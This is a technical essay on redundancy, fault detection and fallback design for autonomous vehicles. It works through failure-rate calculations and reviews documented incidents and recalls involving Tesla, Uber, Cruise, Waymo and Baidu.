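Suppose a planner has a 100 ms deadline and runs in two halves, the second of which usually takes 25 ms and never more than 40 ms. If the first half is still running at 60 ms, the planner may miss its deadline. If it is still running at 75 ms, a miss is likely. An alarm at 60 ms gives 40 ms of warning but also interrupts many runs that would have finished in time. An alarm at 75 ms interrupts fewer of them, but it does not catch a late run whose first half ends at 70 ms and whose second half takes 40 ms.

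A late alarm leaves too little time to switch over, and an early one may make a car brake needlessly in front of a lorry. Newer methods set the thresholds by probability, which helps to balance the two errors but can't remove both. A better remedy is to begin with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. On an early alarm, the car could postpone a lane change, ease off the accelerator and prepare the backup, then switch over only if the result fails to arrive.

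The stopping program also needs processor time, and an overload that triggers it may leave very little. Yano and Azumi would give the stop the highest criticality, ordinary driving a middle level, and logging and displays the lowest, so that the scheduler drops the least critical work first in an overload. They note that researchers have studied separately how to detect an imminent missed deadline, change modes and schedule critical work, but have no analysis that derives all three together. There is also no production-ready, low-overhead detector that monitors whole chains and is connected to the fallback.

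### A complex planner with a checker

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, well-verified one. A decision module lets the complex controller drive as long as the simple one could still take over safely. In the related doer/checker pattern, a complex program (the doer) proposes each trajectory and a checker accepts or rejects it.

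The difficulty is deciding when to intervene. Suppose the simple controller needs 0.3 s to take over and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, the car travels 9 m before braking starts and another 75 m before it stops. If the module checks every 100 ms, it must allow another 3 m, so it has to intervene once a stationary obstacle in the lane is 87 m away. It would therefore override a planner that intended to change lanes at 70 m, even if the neighbouring lane was empty.

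False alarms also arise because a simple checker models the road less precisely than the doer does. It may draw a larger box around a parked van and reject a path that passes the van safely. A more precise checker avoids these alarms but is harder to verify. If the checker takes its list of obstacles from the doer, it will also miss any pedestrian the doer misses.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses a separate AI-based layer to compare every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, according to its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Such a layer can judge many more situations than a short verified program can, but engineers can't verify it as thoroughly. Waymo calls the layer independent, though the post gives no details of its sensors, training data or hardware.

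### Fallback channels and voting

When a trajectory is rejected, the car has none to follow, so designers usually add a fallback channel that continuously prepares a way to stop. An industry working group judged the combination of doer, checker and fallback the most suitable for its highly automated driving example, according to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*. The group said a key challenge was making the parts sufficiently independent.

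Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four designs for a driverless motorway car:

| Design | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Three computers drive in parallel, and voters pass on a result that at least two agree on | Healthy computers can disagree, and two faulty ones can outvote the third |
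| Shared checker | One checker monitors the main and fallback channels | If the checker goes silent, neither channel can be trusted |
| Checker for each channel | The main and fallback channels each have their own checker | The car may drive on without its fallback, exposed to the next failure |
| AD-EYE | One unit sets limits for the main channel, and a separate fallback takes over if it exceeds them | Nothing checks the fallback's trajectory |

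In all four, the car follows a stopping path stored in advance if no usable result remains. The study assumed that each complex unit fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and each simple voter or selector 10⁻⁶ times. In the baseline, 30% of failed complex units produced wrong results instead of going silent, and stopping along the stored path succeeded 85% of the time.

Over 35,000 hours of operation, the design with a checker for each channel was the safest. The voting design kept cars running longest, provided that healthy computers rarely disagreed. The shared-checker design stopped the car after any single failure, so its cars ran for less time but spent little of that time in a weakened state.

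With one disagreement every 10,000 hours, voting became the worst design for both safety and running time. Even that rate looks optimistic, because at ten plans a second, three differently written planners would have to agree on all but one of 360 million plans. If a box lies in the road, one planner may steer left, another may steer right, and the third may brake. All three can be correct, but there is no majority, and averaging left and right steers the car into the box. Voting works better for quantities with one right answer, such as wheel speed, than for trajectories.

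The calculations also show that a long running time can be misleading. AD-EYE cars ran longer on average when a larger share of failures produced wrong results instead of silence, because a silent failure would have stopped the car, whereas a fallback that computes wrong trajectories can go unnoticed until the car needs it.

Drago and colleagues did not test real systems, and their absolute figures depend on assumed failure rates. Their comparison of the designs is more useful because it assumes equally reliable parts for each one. Two of the five researchers work at TTTech Auto, which sells safety software to carmakers.

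### Agreeing on which computer drives

A system with two computers needs a safe way to decide which one is in charge. If a broken cable interrupts the heartbeats between them, each computer stops receiving the other's heartbeats, just as it would if the other had crashed. Both computers send steering commands if the backup takes over while the main one is still driving, but if the backup always waits, no computer controls the car when the main one does crash.

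A leader election algorithm lets redundant computers choose which one is in charge by exchanging messages over the routes that still work. *Redundant Autonomous Driving System with Formally Verified Leader Election Algorithm* (Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed at TIER IV to survive any single failure, including a broken network link. The paper uses formal verification to establish the algorithm's safety and liveness. In leader election, safety normally means that two computers never lead at once, and liveness means that a leader eventually emerges. Testing is weak here because messages can arrive in too many different orders to try them all.

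In simulation, the algorithm finished in a time that Kambe and colleagues consider reasonable, and the car stopped within its lane on bends. But switching over "eventually" could be too late for the steering fault in the example, which leaves only 0.1 s for decision and switchover. Engineers have to establish an upper limit on the switchover time separately.

In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, copies of the ekf_localizer, planning and control nodes run on both the main and the backup computer. These nodes stop the car using dead reckoning, which estimates its movement from onboard motion sensors without matching lidar scans to a map. Errors build up along the way, so a car that starts with a heading error of half a degree and brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² ends up about 1 m to one side. Yano and Azumi do not list object detection among the copied nodes, so the car probably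 cannot react during this stop to another vehicle that pulls into its path.

The public version of Autoware has had no official support for redundant computers, so users have had to add it themselves. In a proposal on GitHub, Autoware developers plan a standard interface for one main and one backup computer. Each computer chooses a behaviour, such as normal driving or an emergency stop, and reports the priority that the designers have assigned to that behaviour. A separate switching function selects the computer reporting the higher priority and connects it to the vehicle. The developers considered a central supervisor that would choose the behaviour, but preferred the switching function because it works with more kinds of hardware.

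The proposal does not include the switching function, so the vehicle's builder must supply it. The switching function also needs protection against faults, since a fault in it could disconnect two healthy computers. It depends on accurate reports from the computers, but a computer that miscalculates without detecting the error will keep reporting a normal priority.

Switching logic is small enough for exhaustive analysis. A model checker explores every state that a model of the logic can reach, including rare combinations that a road test would miss. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) applies model checking to the logic that moves a BMW system to a fallback level. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Terechko and colleagues, 2020) verifies a design that handles several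 faults by using reduced driving modes. Such results still depend on the model's assumptions, so a proof that assumes a failed computer goes silent does not apply to one that keeps sending plausible but wrong commands.

### The backups in a Waymo

Waymo (2017) reported that its vehicles had backup steering, braking, power and computing, and ran thousands of self-checks a second. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the current computer to two independent engines that normally work in parallel as one unit. If one develops a fault, the other takes over.

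Waymo describes a narrower role for the backup computer. It runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main computer has failed. A second braking system can also stop the car. The backup steering has its own controllers and power supplies, and critical systems draw on independent power sources, according to Fox News.

The second computer runs continuously because the car would not have time to wait for it to start after a fault. A computer started only when needed would have to load its neural networks and then process several images before it could track moving objects.

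Waymo does not give a switchover time or failure rate in these descriptions, or say how much of the normal work one half of the new computer can do alone. If full performance takes both halves, then when one fails, the other has to drop some work or run it less often, and that reduced mode needs its own timing analysis.

### Why independence decides the result

If two channels each fail λ times an hour, and the car needs τ hours to stop after the first failure, both fail during the same stop at a rate of

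2λ²τ

The factor of 2 is there because either channel can fail first. With λ = 10⁻⁵ and a 10-second stop, the result is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ per hour. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have one such double failure about every 4,500 years.

If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, this adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ double failures an hour, or 100 FIT. The same million cars would have 40 a year. Shared causes would then produce almost 200,000 times as many double failures as coincidences do, at ten times the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for an ASIL D safety goal. Halving each channel's failure rate would only halve the 100 FIT if the share stayed at 1%. At the original failure rate, engineers would have to cut the share to 0.1% to reach 10 FIT.

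Drago and colleagues assumed a share of 5 to 20%, which would mean 500 to 2,000 FIT in this example. In their model, changing the share hardly affected the probability that a car ends up safe rather than unsafe. But the model assumes that cars run without repairs until they stop for good, so separate failures can accumulate over years, and the stored stop may still save a car that has lost several channels. A real car should go to a workshop after its first failure, so the chance of a second, unrelated failure before it stops is tiny, and shared causes dominate.

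Some shared causes of failure are physical, such as a failed power supply or cooling pump, or water in the computer's housing. Separate supplies and locations help against these. A programming error, a faulty map or a blinding low sun can affect two computers that have no hardware in common. Writing the software twice reduces the problem but does not remove it. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would explain, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the programmers.

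The small figure also assumes that the backup is working when the main channel fails. If only a daily test can detect a failed backup, and the car drives ten hours a day, the backup will have been out of action for an average of five driving hours when the test detects the failure. The double-failure rate then rises to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 900 times higher but still only 0.5 FIT. If the backup is checked only at the annual service, after 400 hours of driving, the rate reaches 20 FIT. The backup therefore needs monitoring as much as the main computer does.

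### Does the main computer have to reach ASIL D?

Alcaide and colleagues argue that a graphics processor needs redundancy when it carries out an ASIL D function, because the supervising microcontroller cannot take over perception if the graphics processor fails. They want to avoid a second, differently designed system because it would roughly double design and verification costs.

Abella and colleagues set the requirement at a different level, accepting a fast processor if a high-integrity microcontroller can manage all its errors and guide the system to a safe state in time. If the microcontroller cannot, the processor needs more support, either built in or from a more capable supervisor. They also point out that a part can be allowed to fail if the system around it tolerates the failure. Alcaide and Abella worked on both papers, which are less opposed than they look. Their main difference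 is whether a controlled stop counts as a safe state that something simpler than the main computer can bring the vehicle to.

If the main computer fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and the limit is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, the simpler fallback may fail in at most one stop in a thousand, even if the monitor detects every failure. The stored stop in Drago and colleagues' baseline fails 15% of the time, which would leave 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour (1,500 FIT), or 150 times the limit. A blind stop would have to succeed far more often than they assumed to be an adequate fallback at motorway speed.

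Even an ASIL D main chip could leave the car without a driver, because a chip can satisfy strict limits on wrong outputs by detecting almost every error and shutting itself down. Alcaide and colleagues propose running each calculation twice on one graphics processor, but the car would still be left without a driver if the whole chip lost power.

It is better to assign the controlled stop to a separate fallback channel that can perceive the road well enough to carry it out. If the main and fallback channels are sufficiently independent, ASIL decomposition allows both to have a rating lower than D. How much the fallback must perceive depends on the vehicle's speed. A slow shuttle may need only a few short-range sensors and a brake, while a car on a motorway needs cameras, radar or lidar that keep working if the main channel fails.

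### When stopping in lane is itself a hazard

The easiest minimal-risk manoeuvre is to brake within the current lane. It requires no gap in the next lane and little knowledge of the surroundings. It is usually a reasonable choice on a slow street with a clear view.

Stopping in lane is much more dangerous just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill. Suppose a driver approaching at 30 m/s first sees the stopped car from 60 m away, reacts in 0.7 s and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver covers 21 m before braking and hits the car at about 68 km/h. Stopping in lane is also hazardous in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine. A fault that stops many cars at once can block traffic across a whole district.

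Stopping partway through a manoeuvre can leave the car in an even worse place. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped partly between two lanes. A driver behind tried to get round it and scraped its side, and a passenger in the Waymo reported a minor injury.

Braking too hard can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a van is following 30 m behind the failing car, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The van can brake at only 5 m/s² and starts braking 0.7 s after the car. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², the van hits it. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the van stops with about 31 m to spare, but the car takes 7.5 s to stop instead of 4.3 s.

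Driving on to a safer place can be worth the extra time. If the surviving channel fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the chance that it fails during a three-minute drive to the next exit is one in two million. That is probably a much smaller risk than standing in a motorway lane for three minutes. The estimate does not hold if the first failure had a cause that could spread to the surviving channel, such as overheating or water, or if that channel cannot perceive the road properly. In those cases, the car should stop sooner.

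The UN rules largely let the manufacturer choose where a car stops, and a poor choice may not appear in the failure reports. In April 2026 SAE, an association of engineers, proposed changes to the guidance on reporting cars that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE reasoned that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stops in its lane just past a blind bend would count as having reached that condition.

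## What has gone wrong on the road and in the code

In most publicly documented failures of driverless cars, the computers were working, as far as outsiders can tell. Better hardware, tighter timing or a second computer would have prevented few of these failures. The evidence comes mainly from crash investigations and the recall reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency, once they decide a product has a safety defect.

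### A short circuit at power-up

Tesla's January 2025 recall is a rare public case of driving computers failing in large numbers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), it covered 239,382 cars, and Tesla expected about 2% of them, or some 4,800, to have the defect. When one of these cars powered up, a reverse current could short-circuit parts of the computer's board. Tesla noticed a rise in replacements in November 2024 and within a month traced it to certain software releases that could increase the reverse current when combined with particular hardware and cold weather. By the end of December, Tesla had 887 warranty claims and knew of no collisions.

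Tesla changed the power-up sequence with a software update and replaced the computer in any car whose board had already shorted. Error-correcting memory and lockstep cores would not have helped, because the boards worked until the software damaged them. A backup might not have helped either, because the short could destroy the primary power component, the secondary one or both. A spare computer of the same design, started by the same software in the same cold, could also have failed.

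If the recalled cars had averaged 200 hours of driving each, 887 failures would amount to about 18,500 FIT. Random faults contributed little to this rate, which is far above the 1,000 FIT assumed earlier for a whole driving computer's hardware.

The fault occurred at power-up, when a car is normally parked. In its filing, Tesla lists only the loss of the rearview camera as a result. Electrek objects that the entire computer fails, and that Tesla mentions the camera because losing it violates a federal safety standard.

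Elon Musk disclosed another Tesla hardware fault at a shareholder meeting, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Self-driving & robotaxis*. He said that a bug in the HW3 chip, used in roughly four million cars, cuts its memory bandwidth to one-eighth of AI4's. Tesla had intended about a third, so the chip has less than 40% of its planned bandwidth. The second chip on each board offers no protection because it has the same bug. Programs that need more bandwidth than the chip can deliver will run late without any error signal.

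### A pedestrian without a history

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 m away, travelling at 71 km/h, and could have stopped in about 28 m.

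The software switched several times between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or travelling along a lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. The software also did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

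Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. To prevent needless hard braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, during which the software could check the hazard and the safety driver could react. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at a little under 30 km/h. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash.

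The software met its timing specification, but the specification was wrong, so a real-time operating system would have carried out the same one-second delay on schedule. A second computer running the same program would have discarded the same history.

The Volvo already had a different kind of backup, its built-in automatic braking, but Uber had switched this off during automated driving so that it and Uber's own system would not interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the case for a separately designed channel is still strong. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history and removed the delay.

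### The wrong manoeuvre after a crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published it in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a move out of the traffic lane. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, who was under the car by then. Cruise had already recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

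The steering, brakes and computer all carried out the software's commands. Pulling over was the wrong choice because the software had not identified what was beneath the car, and a backup computer using the same sensors would not have identified it either. A cautious rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person until a human has checked, although the car may block a lane until then.

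### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Some cars stood at dark intersections until somebody replied, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

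Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with the remaining 4% of stops in Waymo's figures.

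The consequences for emergency services were serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked it, and that another Waymo stopped a fire engine on its way to a fire. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

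The remote-assistance desk was overloaded in the same way as a processor with a utilisation above 1. For example, if 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. This delay can't be predicted from the average response time on a normal day.

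Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). That is fair as far as the driving computer is concerned. But the designers had made a human answer part of the driving loop, apparently without a safe time limit after which a car would clear the intersection by itself. A second onboard computer would have needed the same human answer. The power cut also affected mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), so extra workers might not have reached every car.

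Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake could cause just as many cars to send different requests. According to Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, some robotaxis in December were blocking one another, which makes it harder to clear them one at a time.

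### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan without pulling over. Police attributed it to a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). The Next Web (2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

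Separate hardware faults cannot plausibly explain this. If each car's computer failed 10⁻⁵ times an hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one failure every 100 hours, not 100 in an evening. The failures must have had a common cause, such as a server, a software update or a network. EVMagz reported that customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, but Baidu had published no explanation at that point.

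If a lost connection was the cause, safety had come to depend on the network. A backup computer would have helped only if it could drive off the ring road without the connection.

Smaller stoppages in 2026 had more ordinary causes. On 4 July, Waymo cars ran out of charge in gridlock and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). A larger energy reserve or an earlier return to the depot would have prevented that. On 18 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service during heavy rain. One car had blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026).

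### Closed lanes and healthy computers

Waymo's recalls of June and November 2026 involve no reported computer fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a freeway lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

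Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released another update so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents covered by the November recall, but it still had no permanent remedy by late November.

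The table lists Waymo's 2026 recalls. They cover largely the same growing fleet, so adding the counts would include many cars several times.

| Recall | Defect | Number covered |
|---|---|---|
| May (26E026) | May slow down but not stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 vehicles, according to news reports |
| June (26E035) | May drive at speed into a freeway construction zone | 3,871 fifth-generation systems |
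| November (26E086) | May enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | 4,488 vehicles |
| November, manual traffic control | May respond wrongly to an officer directing traffic | 4,488 vehicles |

Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day. Five did so on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Computers running the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, whether they are in different cars or in the same one. Waymo's separate layer for checking trajectories against traffic laws did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. A checker cannot reject a path for entering a closed lane if it does not recognise that the lane is closed.

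This is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. Information from another source, such as road authorities' lists of planned closures, could help. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned zones in advance. But such lists would not include a roadblock that police set up a minute ago. Rivers describes a Waymo that tried to overtake police slowing traffic in this way and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

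The second November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car may have lost information it still needed, as Uber's did in Tempe, but the published description is too brief to confirm it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

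Behaviour of this kind is also harder to repair than a short circuit, because nobody can test a fix in every possible construction zone the way Tesla's engineers could test a new power-up sequence on a cold board. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall, a software update for cars that moved off before a school bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

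The May recall shows that a car can detect a hazard and still fail to respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a possibly impassable flood and slow down without stopping.

### Bugs in Apollo and Autoware

Companies keep their lists of software errors private, so researchers study open-source programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 16,851 recorded changes to Apollo and Autoware, found 499 bugs, and classified them by 13 causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components.

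Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused about 28% of the bugs, and incorrect configuration about 27%. Concurrency errors, in which threads interfere with or block one another, caused only a small share. Planning was the most affected component and had roughly a quarter of the bugs. About 28% of all the bugs directly affected driving, for example the car's speed or its position in the lane. Many of the others stopped the software from compiling or made it crash, and developers often notice such errors before a car leaves the garage.

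Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected 1,331 bug fixes from the same two projects. Common fixes concerned path planning, the flow of data between parts of the program, and configuration, and some kinds of bug kept recurring. The findings agree with those of the 2020 study, which is reassuring, but the two studies are not independent because Garcia worked on both. Neither study covers a commercial robotaxi.

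A second computer running the same release would not prevent most of these bugs, and neither would a certified operating system. But a separately written checker might catch a dangerous trajectory that one of the bugs produced.

Timing defects are probably more common than these studies suggest. A late result usually leaves no error message, and a developer may fix it by changing a thread's priority or buying a faster computer, without recording a timing bug. A timing defect can also look like a hardware fault, as happened when a default Linux setting caused the Jetson delays. No production-ready tool yet detects missed deadlines across whole chains, so many may go unrecorded even inside the companies.

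### What the public record leaves out

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of a defect. Tesla entered "NR", for not reported, and Waymo left the field blank in its June filing, although both gave partial explanations elsewhere. The form has no question about missed deadlines or processor faults. When Waymo reports that a car failed to recognise a construction zone, the network may have misread the cones, perception may have finished too late, or a message may have been lost. An outsider cannot tell which happened, so a recall may involve a computer fault even if none is reported.

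Companies also decide much of what becomes public. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It released the figures three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality in other cases. San Francisco still did not know where each car had stopped or for how long. The city's own count of 42 incidents is incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

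Some failures are also better documented than others. California makes companies answer questions in public, while the public record of the Wuhan stoppage consists of little more than a police statement and videos. So Waymo's long list of recalls does not show that its cars are less safe than Baidu's.

Near misses are the largest gap in the public record. If a main computer fails and the backup brings the car to a safe stop, there is no crash to report and often no defect to recall. If Waymo's 4,488 cars each drove ten hours a day and each main computer failed 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the fleet would have about 164 such failures a year, or three a week, and all of them could stay out of the public record. The UN guidance proposed in August 2026 would make manufacturers report a loss of redundancy to the authorities, but the public might still not see those reports.
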